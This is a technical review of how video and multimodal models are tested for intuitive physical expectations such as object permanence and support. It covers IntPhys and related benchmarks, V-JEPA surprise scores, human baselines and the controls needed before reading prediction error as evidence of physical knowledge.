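| Split | Scenes | Videos | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debug | 5 | 60 | Fixed camera, bright objects, three renderings of each video | Adjusting a model's settings and checking its sensitivity to noise |
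| Main | 253 | 1,012 | Fixed and moving cameras, at three levels of difficulty | Comparing models |
| Held-Out | 86 | 344 | Moving camera, realistic objects, added distractions | Final test, with unpublished answers |

The easy part of the Main split has plain shapes on a tiled floor. The medium part has more varied backgrounds and textures, and the hard part has realistic objects such as suitcases and air-conditioning units, sometimes with leaves moving in front of the camera.

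Bordes and colleagues could easily have made more videos, since rendering the whole dataset took about an hour, but most would have repeated existing types of scene with different objects because people had to design each type by hand. The 253 scenes in the Main split come from only 16 set-ups. Permanence, immutability and continuity share the same eight, which account for 720 of the 1,012 videos. If a model cannot follow an object under the rotating cup, its scores on all three principles will fall, and a tester could mistake one weakness for three. Because so many videos share a set-up, they are far from being 1,012 independent trials. To learn how well a result carries over to new situations, a tester should therefore leave out whole set-ups while adjusting the model, then test it on those.

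### Human judgements as a baseline

People's judgements show whether the violations are noticeable at all. For IntPhys, 540 people recruited online each rated 40 videos from 1 (most implausible) to 6 (most plausible). Their error rate for object permanence was 18% when the change was visible and 30% when it was hidden. For continuity, the rates were 28% and 47%, so people did little better than chance when the break in an object's path was hidden. Riochet and colleagues suspect that when a second violation undid the first, some people compared only the number of objects at the start and end.

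For IntPhys 2, Bordes and colleagues first showed each rater ten physically possible videos to get them used to the simulator. The raters then judged up to 96 videos on a scale from 1 (completely implausible) to 4 (very plausible). Three people rated each video, and their majority answer was correct for 96.44% of the Main split and 92.44% of the Held-Out split. People were least accurate at noticing changes in an object's properties when the camera moved (90.44%, compared with 97.11% when it was fixed).

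These percentages mean the majority disagreed with the official answer on 36 videos in the Main split and 26 in the Held-Out split. In some of these videos, the violation may be too easy to miss, or the possible version may look wrong. They are worth examining before counting failures on them against a model.

The human figures may also somewhat overstate human performance, because each rater saw all four videos of a scene and could compare them, even though the task was to judge one at a time. Dasgupta and colleagues avoided this by showing each participant only one version of a scene, either the expected or the surprising one. The scoring method also affects error rates. In the IntPhys results that Garrido and colleagues report, the human error rate for permanence is 24% for single videos but 12.5% for pairs. A comparison between people and a model is fair only if both do the same task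 and are scored the same way.

### How matched scenes go wrong

Two renderings of the same scene can differ in ways unrelated to the violation, such as drifting clouds, wind and pixels altered by video compression. The three renderings in the Debug split let a tester measure how much these differences change a model's score. If the model's scores for a possible and an impossible video differ by no more than that, the difference is not evidence of a physical expectation.

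Simple programs can reveal cues that the designers overlooked. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) trained a classifier on colour statistics and differences between frames, then tested it on unseen IntPhys 2 scenes. It scored 50.0%, which is good evidence that those cues do not reveal the answers. Garrido and colleagues ran untrained networks, whose random settings contain no knowledge of physics. These scored between 51% and 52% on IntPhys but averaged 58% on the support scenes in GRASP. A trained model therefore has to score above 58% on those scenes, not just above 50%, to provide evidence of learning.

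#### Violations that also change the motion

An impossible event often contains more movement than its possible counterpart. Garrido and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to make InfLevel usable without its introductory clips. They relabelled the videos on the assumption that every cup has a bottom. In the possible videos, an object dropped into a cup and nothing more happened. In the impossible ones, it fell through and bounced on the table, which is harder to predict whether or not the model has learned that cups hold objects. Accuracy rose after the relabelling, even for untrained networks.

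The imbalance can also be reversed. In one IntPhys pair, three V-JEPA models had larger prediction errors for the possible video in the region where the violation occurred. Xu and Cai suspect this happened because an object moved there in the possible video but was missing from the impossible one, though they have not tested this. A tester can guard against imbalance in either direction by making each movement possible in one context and impossible in another. Hristov and colleagues did this with a sphere that either stops or falls, above either a platform or a gap.

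Recording where and when each violation becomes visible helps, but the standard datasets generally do not include this information. Xu and Cai derived it by comparing the object's outlines in the two videos. The first frame in which the outlines differ marks the start of the violation, and the pixels that differ mark its location. IntPhys 2 has no suitable outlines, so they generated them with separate software. Anyone building new scenes in a simulator can save the outlines during rendering.

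The answer recorded as correct may be wrong if the simulator handles a contact badly. *DominoBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from still images, varies one measurement within each pair of scenes, such as the gap between two dominoes. It keeps a pair only if a separate calculation matches the simulator on both outcomes.

### Friction, liquids and soft objects

The infant experiments are a poor guide to the full range of things a robot needs to predict. IntPhys 2 does not even cover support, so it has no scenes about whether a cup at the edge of a counter will fall. Robots also handle wet plates, full jugs and plastic bags. *Physion++* (2023) tests predictions that depend on mass, friction, elasticity and deformability, and *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) tests video generators on tasks including rolling, friction and balance.

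These properties are harder to fit into matched videos because an unusual result, such as a box sliding slightly too far, is often unlikely rather than impossible. The four-video design can still work if the tester chooses conditions with a clear outcome. A box at rest on a tilted tray begins to slide when the tangent of the angle exceeds the coefficient of static friction, which measures how well the two surfaces grip. At 20 degrees the tangent is about 0.36, so the box should stay put on a rubber mat with a coefficient of 0.6 and slide on smooth plastic with a coefficient of 0.2. Showing both outcomes on both surfaces produces two possible videos and two impossible ones. The videos should first show a hand pushing the box across each surface, since a model may not be able to judge the grip from appearance alone.

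Dasgupta and colleagues' barrier scenes do something similar for soft materials, because an object can pass through a soft barrier but not a solid one. For liquids, a hand could pour either one or two glasses of water into an opaque jug and then empty the jug into a clear bowl. The bowl would end up with either one or two glasses of water, and each amount would be impossible if the hand had poured the other.

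## Measuring a model's surprise and reading the scores

Once a tester has matched videos of the cup and the box, they turn the model's response to each video into a number. For a model that predicts video, this is usually its prediction error. Other kinds of model need other measures, and a high score may not mean the same thing on each.

### Calculating a surprise score

Garrido and colleagues scored V-JEPA with the following procedure, which Bordes and colleagues adapted for the longer videos in IntPhys 2:

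1. Take a short window of video, typically 16 frames, and split it into a context of *C* frames and a future of *M* frames.
2. Run the context through the encoder to get its latent representation.
3. Use the model's predictor to produce a representation of the next *M* frames.
4. Run the whole window through a second encoder, a slowly updated copy of the first, and keep the part that represents the last *M* frames.
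5. Measure the distance between the predicted and actual representations.
6. Move the window forward by two frames and repeat until the end of the video.
7. Combine the distances into one score.

For the window that starts at frame *t*, the surprise is

S(*t*) = ‖predicted representation − actual representation‖₁

The bars with the subscript 1 mean that the tester adds up the absolute differences between matching numbers in the two representations. Taking the mean instead changes only the scale.

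V-JEPA needs no extra training for this test. It learned by predicting masked blocks of ordinary videos, and the test treats future frames as the masked block. Because the test compares representations, not pixels, unpredictable details such as fluttering leaves need not raise the error. But the encoder can also discard details that matter. If a cup has the same representation with and without its handle, the handle's disappearance cannot raise the score.

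The result for a matched pair is the impossible video's score minus the possible video's. Suppose four windows cover the cup video, and the errors for the possible version are 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.52. The errors for the impossible version are 0.50, 0.52, 0.62 and 0.52, because in the third window the model predicted a cup but the counter was empty. The averages are 0.52 and 0.54, so the difference is 0.02. Pairwise accuracy counts any positive difference as a correct answer, so 0.0002 counts the same as 0.02. Xu and Cai also calculate the difference using only the errors at the time and place of the violation.

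The same calculation works for a model that takes the robot's action as an input. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), the surprise score of one such model rose when an object in a simulated scene jumped to a random place.

### Pairs and single videos

Measured differences in surprise between possible and impossible videos are small. For object permanence in IntPhys, V-JEPA's average error was 0.0078 higher for the impossible videos than for their possible counterparts, with scores of about 0.57. The possible videos' scores varied from scene to scene with a standard deviation of 0.016, about twice the effect of the violation. Comparing matched videos cancels out this variation, but a robot that finds the counter empty has no recording of the same moment with the cup still there.

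The maximum error works better than the average for single videos, because it reflects the most surprising moment and depends less on how hard the whole scene is to predict. Averaging also dilutes a brief violation. If the cup video were twice as long, with the same one bad window, the difference in average error would fall from 0.02 to 0.01. But one normal event that is hard to predict, such as an object entering the picture, can determine the maximum. For IntPhys, Garrido and colleagues removed some of these spikes by trying several context lengths from each starting frame and keeping the smallest error.

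The table gives error rates on IntPhys's withheld test videos for people and for the largest V-JEPA model. For single videos, the rate is the chance that a random possible video scores higher than a random impossible one. Guessing gives 50% in every row.

| | Permanence | Shape constancy | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, pairs, average error | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| V-JEPA, pairs, maximum error | 4.4% | 4.4% | 12.9% |
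| People, pairs | 12.5% | 14.5% | 30.0% |
| V-JEPA, single videos, average error | 38.3% | 39.2% | 37.1% |
| V-JEPA, single videos, maximum error | 19.2% | 21.9% | 29.7% |
| People, single videos | 24.0% | 26.0% | 38.0% |

The model was nearly perfect on pairs, but its error rate on single videos was 19% to 30%, even with the better measure. Hidden violations account for most of those errors. With the maximum error, the rate for continuity was 8% when the violation was visible and 44% when it was hidden. A smaller V-JEPA model got 98% of the hidden permanence pairs right, but its error rate was 42% at best when it judged the same kind of video one at a time. A tester who wants to know whether a robot would notice a missing cup should therefore report single-video results as well as pairwise accuracy.

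### Context length and frame rate

Sixteen frames cover about two seconds at 7.5 frames per second, the rate Garrido and colleagues used for V-JEPA on IntPhys. That is too short if the box hides the cup for four seconds. At three frames per second, 16 frames cover more than five seconds. But a cup takes only about 0.4 seconds to fall from a 90-centimetre counter, so the fall would appear in only one or two frames.

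The split between context and future frames also affects the results. A context of two frames, with 14 to predict, often worked best. This can work for hidden objects if the context shows the object just before it disappears and the prediction extends past its return. Garrido and colleagues suggest that V-JEPA may be better at predicting far ahead than at retaining information from early in a long context.

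The reported accuracies use the context length that scored highest for each principle in each dataset. They therefore reflect the model's best performance, but a robot cannot change its settings to suit a violation that has not happened yet. V-JEPA's accuracy dropped only slightly with one context length throughout. Results on GRASP varied most with context length, even for untrained networks, so small differences on that dataset deserve little weight.

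### V-JEPA's results by principle

With the best settings, the largest V-JEPA model reached a pairwise accuracy of 98% on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, scored only slightly above untrained networks.

To see which principles the model had learned, Garrido and colleagues trained a smaller V-JEPA five times and compared it with 20 untrained networks. These are the principles on which training made a statistically significant difference:

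| Dataset | Principle | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Continuity | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| IntPhys | Permanence | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| IntPhys | Shape constancy | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| GRASP | Support | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| GRASP | Permanence | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| GRASP | Continuity | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| InfLevel | Permanence | 72.1% | 52.5% |

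V-JEPA showed no significant gain for colour constancy, solidity or collision in GRASP, or for gravity or solidity in InfLevel. The InfLevel failures are weak evidence about its understanding of physics, because the answer depends on an introductory clip that V-JEPA could not retain. This does not explain the GRASP failures. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the frame rate was too low to capture contact between objects, or that such contact was rare in the training videos.

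The gaps in solidity and collision are serious for a robot arm reaching past the box, because these principles matter most for moving safely among objects. An overall score of 66% does not show these gaps.

### Measures for other kinds of model

#### Asking a multimodal language model

A multimodal language model takes text and images or video as input and answers in text. It provides no prediction error for the video, so the tester has to ask it a question. Garrido and colleagues showed Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of videos and asked which video in each pair broke the laws of physics. Both models scored close to chance, and Qwen2-VL's internal probabilities for the two answers were often near 50% each.

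Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to choose in 10% to 15% of cases, for example by answering that both videos were plausible, and the researchers counted these answers as errors. A model that declined that often and guessed on the rest would score between 42.5% and 45%, so 50% is too high a baseline for Gemini.

Bordes and colleagues asked models about one video at a time and found that the wording had a large effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when answering "yes" or "no" than when answering 1 or 0. Most models did worse with more frames, and some gave different answers to the same question about the same video.

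A high score on this measure shows that the whole system can spot and report a violation, which would be useful in a robot that explains why it has stopped. A low score is harder to interpret, because the cause may be the wording of the question or a frame the software skipped.

#### Comparing likelihoods in video diffusion models

A video diffusion model learns to remove random noise from videos, and it generates a new video by starting from noise and cleaning it up in steps. Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025), in *LikePhys*, turned this into a test. They added the same noise to both videos of a pair at ten different strengths, had the model predict the noise, and measured the average error, called the denoising loss. A low loss serves as a stand-in for a high likelihood. The model makes an error on a pair if

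loss(possible video) ≥ loss(impossible video)

The loss only bounds the likelihood, and the bound may be tighter for one of two videos than for the other. Ranking the videos by loss may therefore give a different order than ranking them by likelihood.

Yuan and colleagues tested 12 models on rendered scenes of solid objects, cloth, liquids and shadows. The best, Hunyuan T2V, had an error rate of 43.6%, or a pairwise accuracy of 56.4%. It got 22% of the pendulum pairs wrong but 77% of the waving-cloth pairs, where it usually gave the impossible video the lower loss. Yuan and colleagues suspect that some impossible motions are easier for a model to reproduce.

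A model's score on the test is somewhat related to the physics of the videos it generates. When people rated the physics of videos made by the same models, the reported rank correlation between their ratings and the test scores was 0.44, which implies that the two rankings agreed on about 72% of model pairs. The method requires access to a model's noise predictions, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial video generators.

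#### Training a classifier on internal states

The tester can also record a network's internal states while it processes possible and impossible videos, then train a separate program, called a probe, to classify the videos from those states. The probe is usually a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the internal state by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.

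Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) applied this to three video diffusion models in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*. They ran the generating process backwards from each test video to noise, recorded the states along the way, and trained classifiers on 60% of the videos from IntPhys and InfLevel. On the remaining videos, judged one at a time, the classifiers averaged 81.3% for the diffusion model WAN-1.3B and 71.4% for a V-JEPA 2 model. The classifiers scored 50% on the compressed video that enters the diffusion model, so the signal arises inside the network.

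Both figures are averages over all the layers of a network, and the information in V-JEPA 2 is concentrated in some of them, so the averages don't show that WAN-1.3B encodes more physics than V-JEPA 2. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, trained a classifier on each layer using IntPhys. Accuracy was near 50% in the early layers, jumped to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through, and declined towards the output. The best layer of WAN-1.3B reached 88.9% in Esmati and colleagues' study, within the same range.

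A classifier can also find information that the model does not use. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) states this limit, and WAN-1.3B seems to be an example. Its pairwise accuracy in Yuan and colleagues' likelihood test was only 52%, although that test used different scenes. When Esmati and colleagues also disturbed one layer at a time during video generation, the layers that most affected the videos' plausibility were mostly not the easiest to read.

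Scores also depend on the type of classifier. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* reports results on MVP, a set of paired, minimally different videos with questions about them. Linear classifiers using V-JEPA's states got 43% to 48% of pairs right, while classifiers that could combine information across time got more than 93%. A more powerful classifier may be extracting information already in the states or computing the answer itself.

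Small datasets add another difficulty. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) trained a linear classifier on 216 IntPhys videos, each described by 768 numbers. With more numbers than videos, a linear classifier can generally fit any labels, even random ones. Alam reduced the 768 numbers to 64 and reversed the classifier's answers whenever it scored below 50% on the validation videos. The reversal makes a useless classifier look slightly better than chance. The classifier scored 70.1% on the best layer of the VideoMAE model but 69.8% on the first layer, so much of the signal may be simple changes between neighbouring frames.

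Prediction error is the most direct of these measures for a safety test when the robot plans with the predictor being measured. If a policy has no predictor, a classifier can show whether the policy has any information about the hidden cup, but the tester still needs other evidence that this information affects the robot's movements.

### Scores on IntPhys 2

V-JEPA's success on IntPhys did not carry over to the more realistic scenes of IntPhys 2. Bordes and colleagues reported these accuracies in 2025:

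| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, Main | IntPhys 2, Held-Out |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o | not reported | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| People | not reported | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The first four models, which predict video, had the easier task of comparing pairs of videos. The people and the language models judged one video at a time. When the predictive models did the same, their scores moved even closer to chance.

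For most models, the Main figures are also the best of about a dozen runs with different settings. A model that guesses would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points over the Main split's 506 pairs. The best of twelve independent rounds of guessing would average about 53.6%, almost exactly what V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 scored. Runs of one model are not independent, so choosing the best probably raises the score by less than this, but V-JEPA 2 is the only predictive model that scored clearly above 53.6%.

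Bordes and colleagues ran each model only once on the Held-Out split, which makes those scores more trustworthy. V-JEPA 2's 56.4% comes from 172 pairs and has a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 64%, so it could be due to chance. Even that interval is too narrow, because many pairs share a set-up. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, by another team, reports a score of 52% for the same size of V-JEPA 2 on IntPhys 2.

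#### Newer results

The highest IntPhys 2 scores from 2026 come from a method that uses no video model. *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) runs each frame of a video through four image encoders, none of them trained on video. The representations of successive frames form a path, and the method measures how irregular that path is, for example by how much the angle between successive steps varies. In each pair of videos, the method classifies the one with the more irregular path as impossible.

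Each of the four encoders alone scored between 58.8% and 61.7% on the 506 Main pairs, slightly above V-JEPA 2. A majority vote of the four reached 77.5%. Using the answer from the encoder with the strongest signal on each pair reached 93.3%, close to the human score.

The encoders' individual scores average 60.5%. If the encoder with the strongest signal was right 93.3% of the time, the other three must have averaged only 49.6%, no better than guessing. Signal strength would then separate knowledge from guesswork almost perfectly. Internò and colleagues also changed some settings between datasets, reading different layers of two encoders for IntPhys 2 than for the LikePhys scenes. Submitting predictions for the Held-Out split to Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* would be a good check.

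Internò and colleagues describe their measure as a correlate of plausibility and do not claim that the encoders represent physics. The measure gives a video the same score played forwards or backwards, so it cannot distinguish a cup falling to the floor from one rising back onto the counter. It also cannot predict what will happen if a robot arm pushes a box. A near-human score on IntPhys 2 is therefore not enough to show that a system has a world model a robot could plan with.

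The scores for multimodal language models are out of date and don't show how well current models would do. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a 2025 model with newer successors, and Internò and colleagues still used the 2025 scores in their 2026 comparison.

### Whether physical expectations have to be built in

Some psychologists believe the core knowledge hypothesis, which holds that humans are born with basic systems for reasoning about objects or develop them very early. Garrido and colleagues argue from V-JEPA's results that a machine does not need such systems built in. V-JEPA has no hand-coded notion of an object and learned from ordinary videos. A version trained on only 128 hours of online tutorials still had a pairwise accuracy above 70% on every IntPhys principle.

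That figure refers to 128 hours of distinct footage. The researchers kept the amount of computing constant, so the model replayed the footage until it had processed the equivalent of 30 years of video. Infants learn without replaying the same five days thousands of times. The choice of footage also mattered. A model trained only on short clips of people handling objects scored almost at chance.

In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues tested whether video from a child's point of view would be better training material. They trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from cameras worn on the heads of three young children, and it scored 50% on IntPhys 2. A V-JEPA model trained on the 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%, and a VideoMAE model trained on SAYCam scored 53%. They concluded that changing the amount and kind of visual data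 may not be enough, and suggested adding information about the child's own movements.

The two findings are compatible. V-JEPA can learn to tell possible from impossible videos in the simple scenes of IntPhys, but it did not learn to do so reliably in IntPhys 2 from either tutorials or head-camera video. All the models in the second study scored near chance, so the study could not show whether one kind of video teaches basic expectations better than another. SAYCam is also an imperfect record of how infants learn about objects, because its recordings begin at six months, when infants already react to some violations of those expectations.

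Garrido and colleagues show that one learning system can acquire some of these expectations without hand-coded objects. This does not tell us how infants acquire theirs, and neither study settles whether human infants have innate knowledge. For someone building a robot, it is more useful to know what kind of training would improve predictions about solidity and collisions. Both teams suggest that a system may need to act on objects, or at least learn from records of action, to understand how objects interact.

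## Checking that surprise is caused by the physical violation

Suppose the video in which the cup vanishes from behind the box gets a higher surprise score than the video in which it is still there. The missing cup may be the reason, but prediction error also rises when other things in a video are hard to predict, such as a fast movement, an odd colour or a new object coming into view. A robot that relied on this score might stop because of unfamiliar wallpaper, yet carry on when a cup had disappeared.

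### What else raises prediction error

Bordes and colleagues plotted V-JEPA's error over time for one scene from the Debug split of IntPhys 2. The error fell while only the covering object was moving, then rose when a ball entered the picture and sped up. When the ball should have reappeared, the error was no higher in the impossible videos than in the possible ones. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* contains similar plots for two pairs of videos, one that every V-JEPA model tested classified correctly and one that they all got wrong. In both pairs, the curves for the possible and impossible videos were nearly the same. The paper concludes that accuracy based on average surprise is "highly sensitive to noise".

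Anything that shifts either the predicted or the actual representation can change the surprise score. Hristov and colleagues showed this with the action-conditioned model from *LeWorldModel* and a simulated task in which a blue agent pushes a grey block. They recoloured the block only in the frame the model had to predict, and left every position unchanged. The new colour was either the agent's blue or an orange that changed the pixels by the same amount. The prediction error was larger for blue in 233 of 256 episodes. The earlier frames and the actions were the same for both colours, so the model made the same prediction, and the difference in error came from how the encoder represented the two colours.

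A tester therefore needs a separate control for each rival explanation:

| Rival explanation for the higher score | Control with the cup and the box |
|---|---|
| The kitchen looks unusual | Recolour or darken both videos from beginning to end |
| An empty counter always scores higher | Show the empty counter after a hand has put nothing behind the box |
| The score is high even when nothing happens | Repeat a single frame for the whole clip |
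| The error comes from another part of the picture | Score only the place where the cup should be, after the box lifts |
| The motion is unusual but not impossible | Mirror the video, turn it upside down or play it backwards |
| Any network would do as well | Score the pair with untrained networks and with a simple measure of how smoothly the images change |
| The score works only when there is a matched video to compare | Set a threshold on some scenes and apply it unchanged to others |

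### A sphere that stops or falls

In their main experiment, Hristov and colleagues show the same two outcomes in two settings. A sphere falls towards a small platform, which is either solid or split by a gap. The sphere then either stops at the height of the platform or continues down to a lower surface. Stopping is physically possible only on the solid platform, and falling further is possible only through the gap.

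Each clip lasts four seconds. V-JEPA 2 received the first second, which ends just before the sphere reaches the platform, and predicted the representation of the other three. In each setting, the clips of stopping and falling begin with identical frames, so the model made the same prediction for both, and any difference in error came from what happened next. Hristov and colleagues rendered 256 configurations that varied the sphere's size, starting position and timing, as well as the colours and the camera position. They made each clip in the original colours, with the hue shifted throughout, and with the hue shifted only in the part to be predicted, for a total of 3,072 clips.

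These are the average results in the original colours:

| Setting | Sphere stops | Sphere falls | Impossible minus possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error | −0.0067 |
| Gap | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error | +0.0069 |

V-JEPA 2's error was higher for stopping in both settings, by 0.0067 on the platform and 0.0069 over the gap, so the model ranked the events correctly over the gap and wrongly on the platform. If its predictions had taken the platform into account, stopping should have added much less error there. The two increases differed by only 0.0002, and the margin of error on each is about 0.0007. With the hue shifted throughout, the difference was just as small but in the opposite direction.

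The four-video design is meant to expose this failure. A model that expected any falling sphere to keep falling would produce these numbers, but the experiment does not establish that V-JEPA 2 had learned this expectation.

#### One threshold for every scene

Hristov and colleagues also tested the score as an alarm. They chose a threshold using 24 other configurations and applied it unchanged to the 256. Balanced accuracy averages the share of impossible clips that the alarm flags and the share of possible clips that it passes, so guessing gives 50%.

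| Setting | False alarms | Misses | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | 100% | 45.7% | 27.1% |
| Gap | 37.9% | 0.8% | 80.7% |
| Both | 69.0% | 23.2% | 53.9% |

The alarm went off every time the sphere came to rest on the solid platform, and it missed nearly half of the cases where the sphere fell through the platform. A robot that stopped at each alarm would stop whenever an object landed safely on a shelf. Shifting the hue throughout the clips reduced overall balanced accuracy to 52.4%.

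A different threshold would not have solved the problem. In random pairs of one impossible and one possible clip, the impossible clip had the higher error 88% of the time over the gap but only 8% on the platform. The alarm would have to flag high errors over the gap and low errors on the platform, so it would first need a way to detect whether anything was holding the sphere up.

A tester who rendered only the gap scenes would have seen 80.7% and might have concluded that V-JEPA 2 had learned that objects need support. Averaging the two settings would also have hidden the pattern, because the differences of −0.0067 and +0.0069 almost cancel.

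The experiment covers one type of scene, with a few cameras and colours and no real footage, so it cannot show how often the error would mislead a robot in a kitchen. The platform and gap scenes also differ in their shadows and in how much of the sphere they hide. The experiment still shows that a high error is not a reliable sign of a violation, because one clear counterexample is enough to establish this.

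### Still frames and changes of colour

If prediction error measures surprise, a clip in which nothing happens should score low. Hristov and colleagues tested this with a smaller V-JEPA 2 model and 192 videos from Physion++, which include collisions and toppling dominoes. They cut each video into windows of 16 frames, then made frozen versions of each window by repeating its first, middle or last frame. The frozen versions scored 0.028 higher than the originals on average. In a typical video, about 84% of the original windows scored no higher than the average of their frozen versions.

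However, freezing a video does more than remove an event. A domino frozen in mid-fall hangs in the air, which is itself impossible, and few training videos are perfectly still. The result is therefore better evidence that the error can be high without motion than that motion has no effect on it. In an earlier pilot with ten of these videos, the score tended to rise with the amount of change between frames (a correlation of 0.60), but six of the ten contained a high-scoring stretch in which almost nothing moved.

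Changing the colours had a smaller effect. Unexpectedly, shifting the hue of a whole clip lowered the error by 0.0031, and darkening it lowered the error by 0.0027. Neither change had a clear effect when it covered only the last four frames. In all these tests, the software encoded the full window before selecting the context, so the later frames could influence the prediction. A robot cannot see future frames, so its error might respond differently.

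An object that turns from green to red partway through a clip violates unchangeableness, so a model should react to it. Recolouring the whole clip removes the sudden change and leaves only the unfamiliar look. In eight scenes, Hristov and colleagues compared sudden colour changes with sudden upward jumps of a quarter or half of the object's diameter. V-JEPA 2's error did not reliably distinguish the two kinds of change, but eight scenes are too few to show that they have equal effects.

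### Six checks on a surprise score

Hristov and colleagues organise their tests into six checks. Readout and geometry examine the model's representation. The other four examine the score itself.

| Check | What the tester does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | Trains a linear classifier on the representation and tests it on new scenes | 57.9% for V-JEPA 2 on IntPhys 2, against 50.0% for simple image statistics |
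| Geometry | Measures how far changes in appearance and physics move the representation, and in which directions | In V-JEPA 2's final layer, a change of hue moved it about four times as far as a violation |
| Action | Keeps the outcome the same but gives the model the wrong action | Error rose in all three action-conditioned models |
| Appearance and static content | Changes the colours or repeats a frame | Error changed in every model tested |
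| Physical validity | Compares possible and impossible events in several settings | V-JEPA 2 was right over the gap and wrong on the platform |
| Calibration | Applies a fixed threshold to new scenes | False alarms on 69% of possible clips |

Anyone who wants to use the score to detect violations should give the most weight to physical validity and calibration, because these two checks test the decisions that would be based on the score. Hristov and colleagues did not run all six checks on any one model, and no model they tested passed either of these two. They also did not set an acceptable rate of false alarms or misses.

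The geometry results did little to explain the errors. Hristov and colleagues tried to predict how much the error differed between impossible and possible clips. Scene type and simple image statistics accounted for about 77% of the variation, and adding distances within V-JEPA 2's final layer raised the figure by only 0.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A tester who finds that a model's internal representations are neatly organized by physical differences cannot assume that this organization predicts the surprise score.

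### Scoring the place and moment of the violation

Even when the impossible video gets the higher score, the extra error may come from a part of the picture where nothing impossible happened. Xu and Cai checked for this by comparing two scores for each pair of videos. The global score averages the error over the whole picture after the videos diverge, while the local score uses only the patches where the object looks different between them.

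They applied both scores to 150 pairs from Physical Concepts. The model was a V-JEPA that they had trained on BabyView, a collection of video from cameras worn on the heads of infants and young children. The table counts the pairs in which each score was higher for the impossible video:

| | Global score right | Global score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Local score right** | 47 | 24 |
| **Local score wrong** | 19 | 60 |

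The global score was right on 66 of 150 pairs (44.0%), and the local score on 71 (47.3%). Both are near chance, since someone guessing would usually score between 42% and 58%. The table therefore provides no evidence that this model detects violations, or that local scoring helps it do so.

The local and global scores disagreed on 43 pairs (28.7%). In one pair, the local score was 0.069 higher for the impossible video, but errors elsewhere in the picture turned this into a global difference of −0.017. In another, the global score was right by 0.0007 while the local score was wrong by 0.032. Of the 66 pairs that the global score got right, 19 had no extra error at the site of the violation, yet pairwise accuracy would count them as successes.

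These figures come from early in training, after 10,000 of 83,250 steps, when the two scores disagreed unusually often. The scores matched on about 89% of pairs both before training and at the end. Because they matched as often for an untrained network, agreement between the scores is not evidence of physical knowledge either.

Local scoring changed the results of other models too. On the continuity pairs, a V-JEPA model trained on SAYCam fell from about 80% to 54%, so most of its apparent success came from outside the violation. The largest original V-JEPA model rose from about 68% to 73%. A tester who reported only global scores would have ranked the SAYCam model above the larger one.

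A low local score does not prove that a model missed the violation, since extra movement in the possible video can mask the response. The local score may also leave out part of the response, because the differences in error spread beyond the marked patches, particularly in the two large models. Xu and Cai therefore recommend reporting both scores.

### Motion that is unusual but possible

Many violations involve abrupt motion, and a model might respond to the abruptness without any expectation about objects. The method of Internò and colleagues helps show how far this explanation goes, because it makes no use of physics. It scores how irregularly an image encoder's representation changes from frame to frame. On the LikePhys scenes, each of their four image encoders got between 78% and 81% of pairs right, far more than any of the video diffusion models. Applied to V-JEPA 2's representations,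 the method scored 59.5% on IntPhys 2, slightly more than the 57.5% from V-JEPA 2's prediction error. A measure can therefore score about 60% on IntPhys 2 without predicting anything about the objects.

Internò and colleagues also compared their measure with brain recordings from 16 adults who watched one object go behind a screen and two come out. Both signals rose when the extra object appeared. While the objects were out of sight, the brain signal stayed high, as it does when people keep track of hidden things, but the measure dropped almost to zero. A test with only visible violations could not have revealed this difference.

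*Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* (Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod, 2026) separates unusual motion from impossible physics by transforming whole videos. Mirroring a video from left to right leaves its physics intact. Turning it upside down makes objects fall upwards, and playing it backwards can make a rolling ball speed up by itself. All three transformations preserve the basic statistics of the motion. A model that has learned about gravity and momentum should therefore show higher surprise on upside-down and reversed videos but not on mirrored ones.

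| Transformation | Expected | V-JEPA on GRASP | V-JEPA on IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right mirror | No surprise | No surprise | Surprise |
| Upside down | Surprise | Surprise | No surprise |
| Backwards | Surprise | Surprise | No surprise |

V-JEPA behaved as expected on GRASP, but on IntPhys it showed the opposite pattern, reacting to mirrored videos but not to reversed ones. The reaction to mirrored videos is harder to reconcile with physical understanding, particularly since the V-JEPA models of Garrido and colleagues saw randomly mirrored videos during training. The missing reaction to reversed videos is weaker evidence against such understanding, because some scenes, such as an object sitting still behind a screen, look equally natural in both directions. Hu and colleagues presented these findings in a conference abstract that gives the direction of each effect but not its size.

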